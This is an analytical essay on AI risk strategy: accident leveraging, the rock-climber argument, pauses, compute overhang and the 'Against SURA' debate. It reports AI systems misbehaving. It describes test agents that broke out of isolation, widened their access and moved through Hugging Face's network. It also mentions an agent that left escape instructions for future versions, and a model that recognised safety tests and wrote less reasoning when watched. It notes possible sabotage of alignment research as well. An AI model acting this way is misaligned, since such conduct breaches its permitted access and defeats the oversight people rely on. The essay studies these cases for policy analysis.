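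Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the aligned ones. Aligned systems might also be weaker because of the safety tax. The model also assumes that each system's alignment is independent, but if every company trains its AI in much the same way, one mistake could misalign them all. Humanity would then have to hope for Dung's version, with no AI on its side.

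Anyone who takes this story seriously should want several developers with different training methods, and limits on how much computing power any one AI can control. They should also fund ways to detect secret cooperation between AI systems, since Dung's version depends on the systems failing to coordinate. In the version with aligned systems, giving those systems extra computing power could make up for the safety tax.

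This programme conflicts with parts of the restraint view. One possible condition for ending Plan S is a single AI project under international monitoring, which would remove the rivals that this story relies on. Keeping several independent developers in business would also mean that more parties had to be persuaded to accept a ban and inspected under it.

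## Does preventing AI accidents make a ban less likely?

Better oversight means fewer AI accidents, but an accident may be what persuades governments to ban dangerous research. Cappelen and colleagues therefore argue that much of today's safety work, by preventing visible harm, may also prevent the public alarm that a ban depends on. The survival stories conflict most sharply here, because someone who expects a ban to save humanity has a reason to regret safeguards that others would welcome.

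### The Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary case they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, developers build an AI system that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it from doing so. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. AI companies then build a stronger system that can get past the 2030 technology. They release it in 2040, and it destroys humanity.

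The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban on research into more capable AI would make humanity more likely to survive.
2. Governments are more likely to adopt such a ban after a serious AI accident.
3. Safety work makes serious accidents rarer.
4. Therefore, safety work makes a ban less likely, and with it survival by that route.

The lower chance of a ban is a drawback to weigh against the good that safety work does. It doesn't follow that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing it saves the people it would have killed and may hardly change the chance of a ban. A delayed ban also gives people longer to enjoy the benefits of AI. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the size of the drawback is difficult to estimate.

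Few people would deny that safety work makes accidents rarer, and people who expect alignment to succeed will care less about a ban. The dispute is over whether accidents lead to bans. The Crucial Scenario makes that link look strong by assuming that nobody reacts when an AI nearly destroys a city. But Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that a near-accident might be enough to produce a ban. Their scenario is most believable if the company keeps the episode quiet, or if officials take the safeguard's success as proof that the system works.

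### Which accidents could lead to a ban

Larger accidents are more likely to produce a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose a small accident has a 90 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban. Suppose a large one has a 5 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of leading to a ban. The chance of a ban is then 0.9 per cent from the small accident and 2 per cent from the large one. An accident could also be so large that too few people survive for a ban to matter.

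To lead to a ban, an accident also has to be clearly caused by AI. People tend to blame human error, and often they are partly right. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Even when an AI system was involved, it may be unclear whether to blame the system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer.

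Finally, the accident must be hard to fix, because governments have little reason to ban the technology if engineers can correct the fault with a small change. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined the responses to 1,060 AI incidents. Technical changes followed 112 of them, and changes in law or policy followed 79. The 79 include changes to companies' own policies, such as a Dutch translation of TikTok's privacy policy, so new laws followed fewer than 79 incidents. Most of these incidents were far less severe than the destruction of a city, but they suggest that people usually try to repair an AI system before they restrict it.

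An accident with all these features could also help rival governments coordinate. Each might be willing to ban something but not know what the others would accept, and the capability that caused the accident would be an obvious first thing to ban.

Cappelen and colleagues propose *accident leveraging*, which is working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They leave the details open. Supporters could fund independent investigators to establish quickly what an AI system did, and lawyers to have a bill ready before public attention fades. They could also prepare evidence about whether any proposed fix would work on stronger systems.

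Cappelen and colleagues mention, without recommending it, that someone who wanted a ban badly enough might fake an accident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns of a similar danger after a ban. If governments treated a lack of incidents as a reason to relax restrictions, people who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. Trustworthy investigators of incidents would therefore protect AI companies as well as the public.

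### Liability after harm or licensing before release

Governments could require a company to obtain a licence before releasing a model, after tests for dangerous capabilities. Or they could let companies release what they like and hold them liable for any harm. Cappelen and colleagues think that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. They would also hold the AI industry as a whole responsible, because the public may let other companies continue if it blames only a few bad actors.

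That seems a weak reason to oppose licensing. A licensing agency would give a government inspectors and the legal power to refuse a release, which would help it enforce a ban. Lawsuits usually concern what one company did wrong, so they could encourage people to blame a few bad actors, which Cappelen and colleagues want to avoid. Liability also deters a company less when the harm is greater than it can pay for. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a trillion dollars of damage than from $100 billion, and nobody could sue it after human extinction. Someone hoping for a ban could reasonably support licences for the most powerful models and liability for whatever harm still occurs.

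### The doomed rock climber

The rock climber argument, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, is an even broader challenge to safety work. A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would only help her get higher before she falls. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

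In the simplest version of the argument, it is certain that she will fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that the chalk will make her fall from higher up. The main version keeps the first certainty but replaces the other two with expectations. For AI, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne need four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
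2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. A safety measure raises the level of power that people should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that people shouldn't adopt the safety measure. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

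For AI, the first three premises are all open to doubt. A failure that kills 10,000 people may be likely over thousands of years, but a technical plateau or an early ban could prevent it. More powerful AI might also provide better protection, so failing later wouldn't always be worse. And some safety measures hold AI back. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the main measure safety advocates want is a halt, which would stop the climber from going any higher. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne could accept this, since they are criticizing safety work that lets development continue, and they name a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

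More seriously, the premises concern only the first failure. The climber's fall ends her climb, but after an AI disaster, companies might fix the fault and carry on. Suppose AI would kill 10,000 people in 2030 and a million in 2040, and a safeguard would prevent only the 2030 disaster. The first failure would then be a hundred times worse, but the safeguard would have saved 10,000 lives. It would do harm overall only if the 2030 disaster would have prevented the 2040 one or made it much smaller. The climber argument, like the Crucial Scenario, therefore depends on accidents leading to restraint.

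Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection. In the example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They agree, but reply that nobody can be so sure that later AI disasters are unavoidable. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing the earlier disasters could also bring the final one closer, because AI that looks safe attracts more investment.

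Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call this kind of reply *holism*, because it considers more than the first failure. Another holist might say that a serious failure teaches people more than a minor one, as a broken ankle might teach a climber to take more care. They answer that the original argument applies again to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. In a footnote they consider a bolder version, in which a late and serious failure ends AI development for good, whereas an early one would have been too mild to do so. They call this somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive answer. The bolder version is in tension with the case for accident leveraging, which says that larger accidents are more likely to produce bans. If only a large accident can produce a ban, safeguards that prevent small ones do little to hinder a ban campaign.

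A third kind of holist thinks AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider that a gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Other replies come from optimists, who deny that failure is certain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that reducing the number of disasters isn't enough, because a longer wait makes the next one worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt it can, for the same reasons they doubt long-term oversight.

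The last group accepts that AI will fail but wants to limit the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to treating the victims of a particular accident, but they point out that some harm is irreversible. They also warn that measures to limit damage can change when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure in year ten does 100 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year five (25 units) or year fifteen (225 units), the expected harm is 125 units.

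Even so, they think that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. An AI safeguard could work the same way. Keeping hospital computers separate from one another, for example, makes it harder for a hostile AI to get in and limits the damage if it does. Funders worried by the climber argument should prefer measures like this to ones whose main effect is to let a company release a stronger model.

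### Using accidents and allowing them

Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who believes that AI threatens humanity but knows that no ban would pass. He interprets the safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident that will change people's minds. She argues that he would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others, which many moral views forbid. Some of those views would judge him less harshly if he had interpreted the rules loosely to promote economic growth and the accident was an unintended side effect. But then he wouldn't be aiming for an accident severe enough to cause a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive. Vredenburgh concludes that if officials respect these moral limits, humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

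Cappelen and colleagues reply that accident leveraging means putting more resources into turning accidents into policy after they happen, not causing them. They also deny that it means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. Nobody does everything possible to prevent accidents, so in a loose sense everyone allows them. In the morally relevant sense, people allow an accident when others would ordinarily expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it.

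This defence works well for a campaigner who drafts a bill after a disaster, but not for a regulator or a safety engineer, whose job is to prevent accidents. It is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion that supporters may prefer liability partly because it prevents fewer accidents. Someone who chooses a weaker law for that reason is doing more than responding to accidents after they happen. Accident leveraging is much easier to defend if its supporters choose laws for other reasons.

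### Whether caution could produce a ban without an accident

Governments could ban dangerous AI as a precaution, without waiting for a disaster. Under one version of the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that this principle would lead to a ban, because what it recommends depends on how many decisions the government considers at once.

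Suppose each new AI model adds a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the government won't accept a risk above 5 per cent. A hundred such models would together carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent, so the government should reject the whole series. But if it judges them one at a time, it will approve every one, since each brings large benefits at a small risk. The principle leaves open whether to assess the risk of each model or of the whole series, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to think short-term, as they have with climate change. This is one reason she thinks an accident is more likely than calm reflection to lead to a ban.

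She also points out that accidents are less useful as warnings about risks that build up slowly. In her banking example, the system absorbed the early failures so easily that they didn't lead to stricter rules. So someone worried about slow damage from AI can't count on getting a warning in time.

Cappelen and colleagues largely agree with her about politics but think the principle, applied ideally, would still lead to a ban. This year's AI research makes next year's more likely, partly because people come to depend on AI, so a careful government would count some of the later risk against this year's decision. The total risk must also cross the limit eventually, even if nobody can say exactly when. A government could set a limit for the whole series in advance and require regulators to keep a running total. That would be difficult because the individual estimates would be rough and companies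 would dispute them, but it would at least give officials a reason to refuse a model that looks harmless by itself.

### Unrest over automation

There may also be no warning. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) point out that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to win. They therefore suggest using unrest over lost jobs to build support for a ban. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could organise across borders and demand a global ban on the most advanced AI research. Small businesses and employers' groups might join if they also stood to lose money. Mass unemployment would be harder for a company to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident would be.

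The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear gradually, many workers find new ones, and those who don't may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore say it might make sense, for a time, to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as taxes on AI use or a universal basic income. They acknowledge that this could backfire. Unemployed skilled workers might turn to terrorism, voters might choose authoritarian governments that won't cooperate, and tension between countries could raise the risk of nuclear war.

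They concede that their plan is ethically dubious but think it less dubious than leveraging accidents, because society generally accepts that a company may replace workers with machines. This comparison seems too generous to the plan, because a company that buys a machine is usually trying to save money, whereas a campaigner who opposes unemployment support to keep people angry wants them to suffer. The plan might also require secrecy. Some members of the AI safety movement would speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and the alliance could collapse if those workers found out.

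Another weakness is that AI might become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for new models unless companies can sell the existing ones, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. But sales could grow quickly without mass unemployment, and companies sometimes keep their strongest models for internal use.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that labour unrest would produce a lasting global ban. They point to the Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machines in the nineteenth century and failed. Any country that refused to join a ban would gain a large advantage in economic growth, and unhappy workers in the United States can do little to change China's AI policy. Fast automation would also bring the points of no return closer. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this would outweigh the extra public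 support for a ban.

Someone who wants an alliance with workers could avoid the worst of this by helping them. A union that wins better unemployment pay can still campaign for a slowdown, and its members have no reason to feel betrayed by their allies.

### What earlier accidents changed

Cappelen and colleagues find some encouragement in how accidents have held back other technologies. They say that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors harder to build. They note that no American nuclear plant has been built from scratch since Three Mile Island in 1979, although that accident injured nobody.

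The nuclear example is weaker than it sounds. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and two new reactors started operating at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, though on a site that already had reactors. After Fukushima, Germany closed its remaining reactors while China kept building new ones. A similar split over AI would be a serious problem for a ban, because one large country that kept developing it could still endanger everyone.

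In both examples, people also had alternatives. Passengers could cross the Atlantic by ship and soon by aeroplane, and utilities could burn coal or gas. An AI ban would be easier to accept if, like Plan S, it left existing models available.

Other accidents led to repairs. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, but they let it fly again once Boeing had changed it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that fatal crashes of self-driving cars also quickly led companies to pause. Uber stopped its tests within nine days of a death in Tempe, Arizona. The paper finds no comparable restraint after new tools made deepfakes easier to produce, because so many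 anonymous people were using the tools. Accidents may therefore do more to restrain AI while a few well-known companies control the strongest systems.

Large numbers of deaths don't guarantee action either. Cappelen and colleagues note that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet cars keep getting bigger. None of the successful examples has lasted close to a thousand years. Scientists have also agreed on restrictions without waiting for a disaster, as they did for new DNA research at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. These cases suggest that accidents can help to produce restrictions, but they give little support to the idea that one accident would produce a lasting global ban.

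### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the agents exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing systems, then gave themselves wider access and moved through its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models, though SecureWorld noted that nobody outside the company had confirmed this.

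Other disclosures followed. On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI agents also hijacked a public website, according to Homeland Security Newswire, and in September the Associated Press reported that some OpenAI agents had probed US government sites.

These incidents killed nobody. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was fairly clear, because OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but so was the repair, which was to isolate the agents properly. By Cappelen and colleagues' criteria, the break-in should have attracted attention without leading to a ban, and so far that is what has happened.

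The first political response came within days. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) described separate demands for information from OpenAI. One came from Republican senator Josh Hawley, who used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). This is close to accident leveraging, because Hawley connected a limited break-in to a much larger danger.

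Hawley proposed liability as the remedy, which he summed up at a Senate hearing on 30 September as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, a legal group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and didn't ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the break-in was serious. Winning the suit would usefully limit what agents may do, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from building more capable ones.

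OpenAI also responded by pausing some of its training, and Amodei called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, not enforceable in court. A few days earlier, Axios reported, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The channel could help both governments respond to the next accident together, but it doesn't commit either of them to stop any AI development.

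In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans for investigations after the new Congress meets in January 2027. But on 1 December, Lau and colleagues still thought it was unclear what Congress would do about AI and that the states might act first.

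The break-in does not explain all of this. Voters were also thinking about data centres, and the United States and China had other reasons to talk. By the start of December, less than five months had passed, which is little time to write a law, let alone a treaty. The incidents provide no evidence about how governments would react to thousands of deaths. They do show that an AI accident can get the attention of both American parties without killing anyone, and that this attention can lead to something much weaker than a ban.

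They also show how easily a campaign could choose the wrong target. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safety restrictions on leading AI models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. At the time, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A broad ban could have taken away the model Hugging Face used, while leaving OpenAI free to build stronger agents.

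People can also blame AI for accidents it didn't cause. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that in November, two senators asked the White House for better defences and security standards for AI agents, shortly after computer failures halted US air travel and disrupted some banking. The top US homeland security official said those failures came from ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. Campaigners who had been too quick to blame AI would have been less credible the next time.

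If OpenAI had kept its agents contained in July, much of this political activity might not have happened, so preventing accidents probably does prevent some political action. But the public could have been warned without a successful attack. In a letter to OpenAI on 3 August, state attorneys general cited reports of earlier red flags inside the company. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* by digitalspirits, one agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's systems. An independent investigation of those instructions could have warned the public before any agents reached Hugging Face.

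Laws that require companies to report near misses, and give outsiders the right to investigate them, would let safety teams prevent accidents without hiding the danger. With such laws, the safeguard in the Crucial Scenario would still save the city, but everyone would learn how close the city came to being destroyed. Campaigners would have a weaker case for a ban than if the city had been destroyed, but they would be better placed to make it. As Sterri and Skjelbred observe, it is hard to use an accident convincingly after doing nothing to prevent it.

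## Does slowing AI development help or hurt alignment research?

After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, but not a ban. Most supporters of a slowdown expect alignment researchers to use the extra time well. Critics reply that slowing AI can also slow alignment research. Both can be right, because "slowing down" covers very different policies. Governments or companies could stop all AI work, limit the training of new models, delay the release of finished ones, or limit everything except safety research.

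### What the extra time is for

Carlsmith thinks safe development depends on three abilities: developing each new level of AI capability safely (*safety progress*), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be (*risk evaluation*), and steering or holding back development when safety requires it (*capability restraint*). A slowdown would also apply to Anthropic, where Carlsmith works.

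Restraint does little good without risk measurement and safety progress. A company that can stop but can't measure risk won't know when to stop or when it may start again. Stopping also only delays the danger if there is no progress on safety.

Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and alignment research needs three more years at its present speed. A one-year pause would be just long enough if research continued at that speed. If the pause cut research to half speed, the year would add only six months of work, and the pause would have to last two years. Most objections to slowing down are reasons why a year of pause might add much less than a year of research at the present speed.

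Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once it is safe enough. The simplest halt involves only red-lighting, but he thinks a workable one also needs room for alignment research and some way to green-light the next step. Governments could work out how to provide these later, but they would need to do so quickly if the halt did not fully stop progress.

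### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Amodei (2026) argues in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to work on, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or engage in serious deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

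That is a good reason to think a slowdown is worth more now than it was three years ago. But the same reasoning could justify postponing every slowdown, because the next model will always resemble the dangerous ones more closely than the current model does.

Researchers do learn from each new generation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how some of them have become more hopeful because models have improved gradually, which lets people try a safeguard, see where it fails and correct it on the next version. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is one of those who rely on this. A long freeze would interrupt the process. It wouldn't interrupt work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately produce a misaligned model on a small scale and test remedies on it. (The name refers to the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists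 use.)

Some problems appear only once a model is capable enough. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity that also covers AI risk, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that safety testers were testing it. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour properly in a model too weak to recognise a test. But now that such a model exists, a freeze would give them time to study it before they had to deal with a stronger one. This favours development in steps, with a long period of study after each.

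Stopping all AI work would hurt alignment research most, because researchers would lose access to existing models. A limit on training would leave those models available. Delaying release is trickier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company's own safety staff could then study its newest model while everyone outside worked on older ones. Even the safety staff wouldn't gain much time, because their colleagues could already be using the model to build its successor. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would help outsiders study new models but wouldn't give safety researchers more time.

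### When computing power piles up

Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, companies can use all the new chips at once, and AI may improve in one leap. People who worry about this call the unused potential an overhang. A leap would skip the intermediate models on which researchers might have discovered their mistakes, and Carlsmith also worries about its effect on a society that hasn't adapted.

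If the stock of chips doubles every year during a three-year ban, companies will have eight times as many at the end. On the figures ChinaTalk used, sixteen times the computing power is worth about 13 months of progress, so eight times is worth about ten months. If researchers also keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the combined effect is equivalent to 216 times the computing power, or roughly 25 months of progress. AI would still be about 11 months behind where it would have been without the ban, but two years of improvement could arrive in a single training run.

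This probably overstates the leap, because new methods are hard to develop without large training runs to test them. It still shows that an overhang can cancel most of the time a badly designed pause seems to gain.

The problem comes from limiting only training and then lifting the limit all at once. If governments instead let the permitted amount of computing double every three months, the same 216-fold increase would take almost two years, and researchers could study new models along the way. 80,000 Hours describes a speed limit of this kind, with a slowly rising cap on the computing used for a single model. As with Plan S, better methods would gradually make the cap less effective. Limiting the supply of chips would shrink the overhang further. Delaying release doesn't create an overhang in training, because training continues, but the public might get several generations of improvement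 at once.

### When a careful company stops alone

A company can slow down by itself in two ways, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead and dropping out of the race. A company burns a lead when it is ahead, pauses to work on safety, and resumes before anyone overtakes it. The pause can last only as long as the lead, which may be small if everybody is racing to get one. A company drops out when it stops even though it will fall behind. It can still publish safety research for others to use, but less careful companies will build the most powerful systems.

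A company that pauses alone is likely to fall further behind as AI does more of the research. At present, a one-month pause gives its rivals about a month of progress. 80,000 Hours considers a rival whose AI can do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night. That rival might make several months' worth of progress during the same pause. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company that intends to pause alone therefore has a reason to do it early, whereas Amodei's gold mine argument is a reason to wait for models worth studying.

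However, the rival may not keep racing. The usual model of an AI race is the prisoner's dilemma, which Carlsmith thinks may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Carlsmith's probabilities can be combined with illustrative values for each outcome: 100 points for surviving in a world led by your own country, 70 in one that neither country dominates, 40 in one led by the rival, and 0 for extinction. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 points on average and holding back is worth 63. If the rival rushes, letting it win is worth 16, which is less than racing is worth. Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. This makes trust much more valuable, because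 a country that credibly holds back gives its rival a reason to hold back too. Carlsmith adds that real governments may not believe in the danger, in which case they would rush regardless.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026, people who all take the danger of AI seriously argued at length about whether to stop alone. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, coined the term SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in a post opposing it. He used it for the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if others keep racing, and that worried employees should resign whatever their job is.

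Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a global pause, and he groups every version of it, including Plan S, under Plan A. But he expects Plan A to fail. He thinks much of humanity's chance then lies in everything else, which he calls Plan C, and that Plan C depends on companies that care about alignment. In Plan C, these careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before the careless ones catch up. If the careful companies have shut down and their worried employees have left, nobody remains to do this.

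Plan C uses up a lead in AI development to do alignment research, so its value depends on how much research can be done in that time. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander gives a really good version a 90 per cent or better chance of working. Oliver Habryka answers that it is extremely wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explains that his overall P(doom) is 25 per cent, and that a very good Plan C should carry a little less than half that risk. This is weak support for the 90 per cent figure, because he bases it on his general optimism and doesn't estimate what researchers could do in six to twelve months.

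In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that the plan amounts to accelerating AI development. He compares it to openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI. The tone is different, he says, but in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build the dangerous thing first. He claims only medium confidence. A company that speeds up to gain a lead also pushes its rivals to speed up, which leaves all of their safety teams less time for alignment research.

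Mowshowitz also thinks that building something that might kill everyone is wrong, and that employees who resign and raise the alarm help bring about a pause. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful person quit, but he doubts that a few more resignations would hurt it. There is some evidence that raising the alarm helps. In *The Curve Bends You*, written after an October conference, Mowshowitz credited AI companies' new willingness to speak up partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a public warning, and partly to the Hugging Face break-in.

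The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited or conditional pause. One company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, on terms that suit how its teams work. It moves the staff who did that work to alignment and to improving its products, and it resumes training if nobody else pauses.

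Alexander's side might prefer that a company promise to stop if others do. Irving replies that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to get. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. His own plan partly shares this difficulty, because the company must make the same judgement before it resumes.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Irving would have one of those companies pause first. For alignment research, Irving's version looks better than either quitting or racing. It moves capability researchers to alignment work for a while,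 and if the pause is short and comes before AI can do most of the research, it delays the company by little more than the length of the pause.

### When AI does the alignment research

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and Carlsmith thinks it is important to have AI systems do much of the work. If they can, the timing of a slowdown matters a lot. Suppose 500 people work on alignment, and a future generation of AI could add the equivalent of 5,000 more. A year's pause before that generation exists would give 500 researcher-years of work, compared with 5,500 for a year's pause just after it arrives. Someone who believes these numbers would want to save most of the slowdown for when AI is good enough to do research but not yet able to take over.

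No one knows whether there will be a period when AI models can do alignment research but are not yet dangerous, or whether anyone would recognise it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but fell short on the research itself. A model that can reliably do that research may also be able to do a lot of harm.

In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz says the AI companies plan to fix the ordinary faults in present AI and then have it work out how to align its successors. He thinks this plan is close to suicidal. Alignment is among the hardest things to get right, so he expects even a well-meaning AI to make mistakes, and each mistake would pass to the next generation and grow. He also reports that the companies are terrified that they are moving too fast to manage even the first step. If he is right, a slowdown helps them carry out a bad plan more carefully, and researchers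 would do better to spend the time looking for another one.

Adding researchers also can't shorten every task. If a project needs four six-month experiments, each designed around the results of the last, it takes two years whether it has ten researchers or ten thousand. AI might make each experiment faster, but some delay would remain. The more alignment research works this way, the more it needs extra time rather than extra researchers.

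A complete stop would keep AI systems from doing alignment research. So would a limit on all the computing power that companies use for research, unless safety work were exempt. The waiting period that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, is a better fit because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. As he words it, a company could still use the model for alignment research in the meantime, although it would be wise to check first that the model wasn't sabotaging the results.

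An exemption like this depends on how well safety research can be distinguished from capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment research, but it also helps sell subscriptions, so companies would be tempted to describe ordinary product work as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check how the exempt computers were being used, and requiring companies to publish exempt research would remove much of the advantage of cheating.

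Some supporters of a slowdown would not exempt alignment research. In Liron Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper supports a pause but would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is less worried about rogue AI than about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and a public that can no longer resist them. AI that obeys its makers could make that worse. Anyone who shares his view should judge a slowdown by its effect on governance and not count faster alignment research as a benefit.

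### What the companies did with their 2026 pauses

In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Axios reported that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that the training run restarted on 28 August, and it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

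The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. In Carlsmith's terms, OpenAI had shown some restraint, but its risk evaluation wasn't good enough to justify a green light. More weeks of the same tests might not have helped. The testers needed a better kind of test, and developing one takes research.

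Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The break-ins by its own models and the Hugging Face attack had all begun in tests. In these cases the dangerous activity was a kind of safety work, so it is risky to exempt safety research from a slowdown without asking how it is done.

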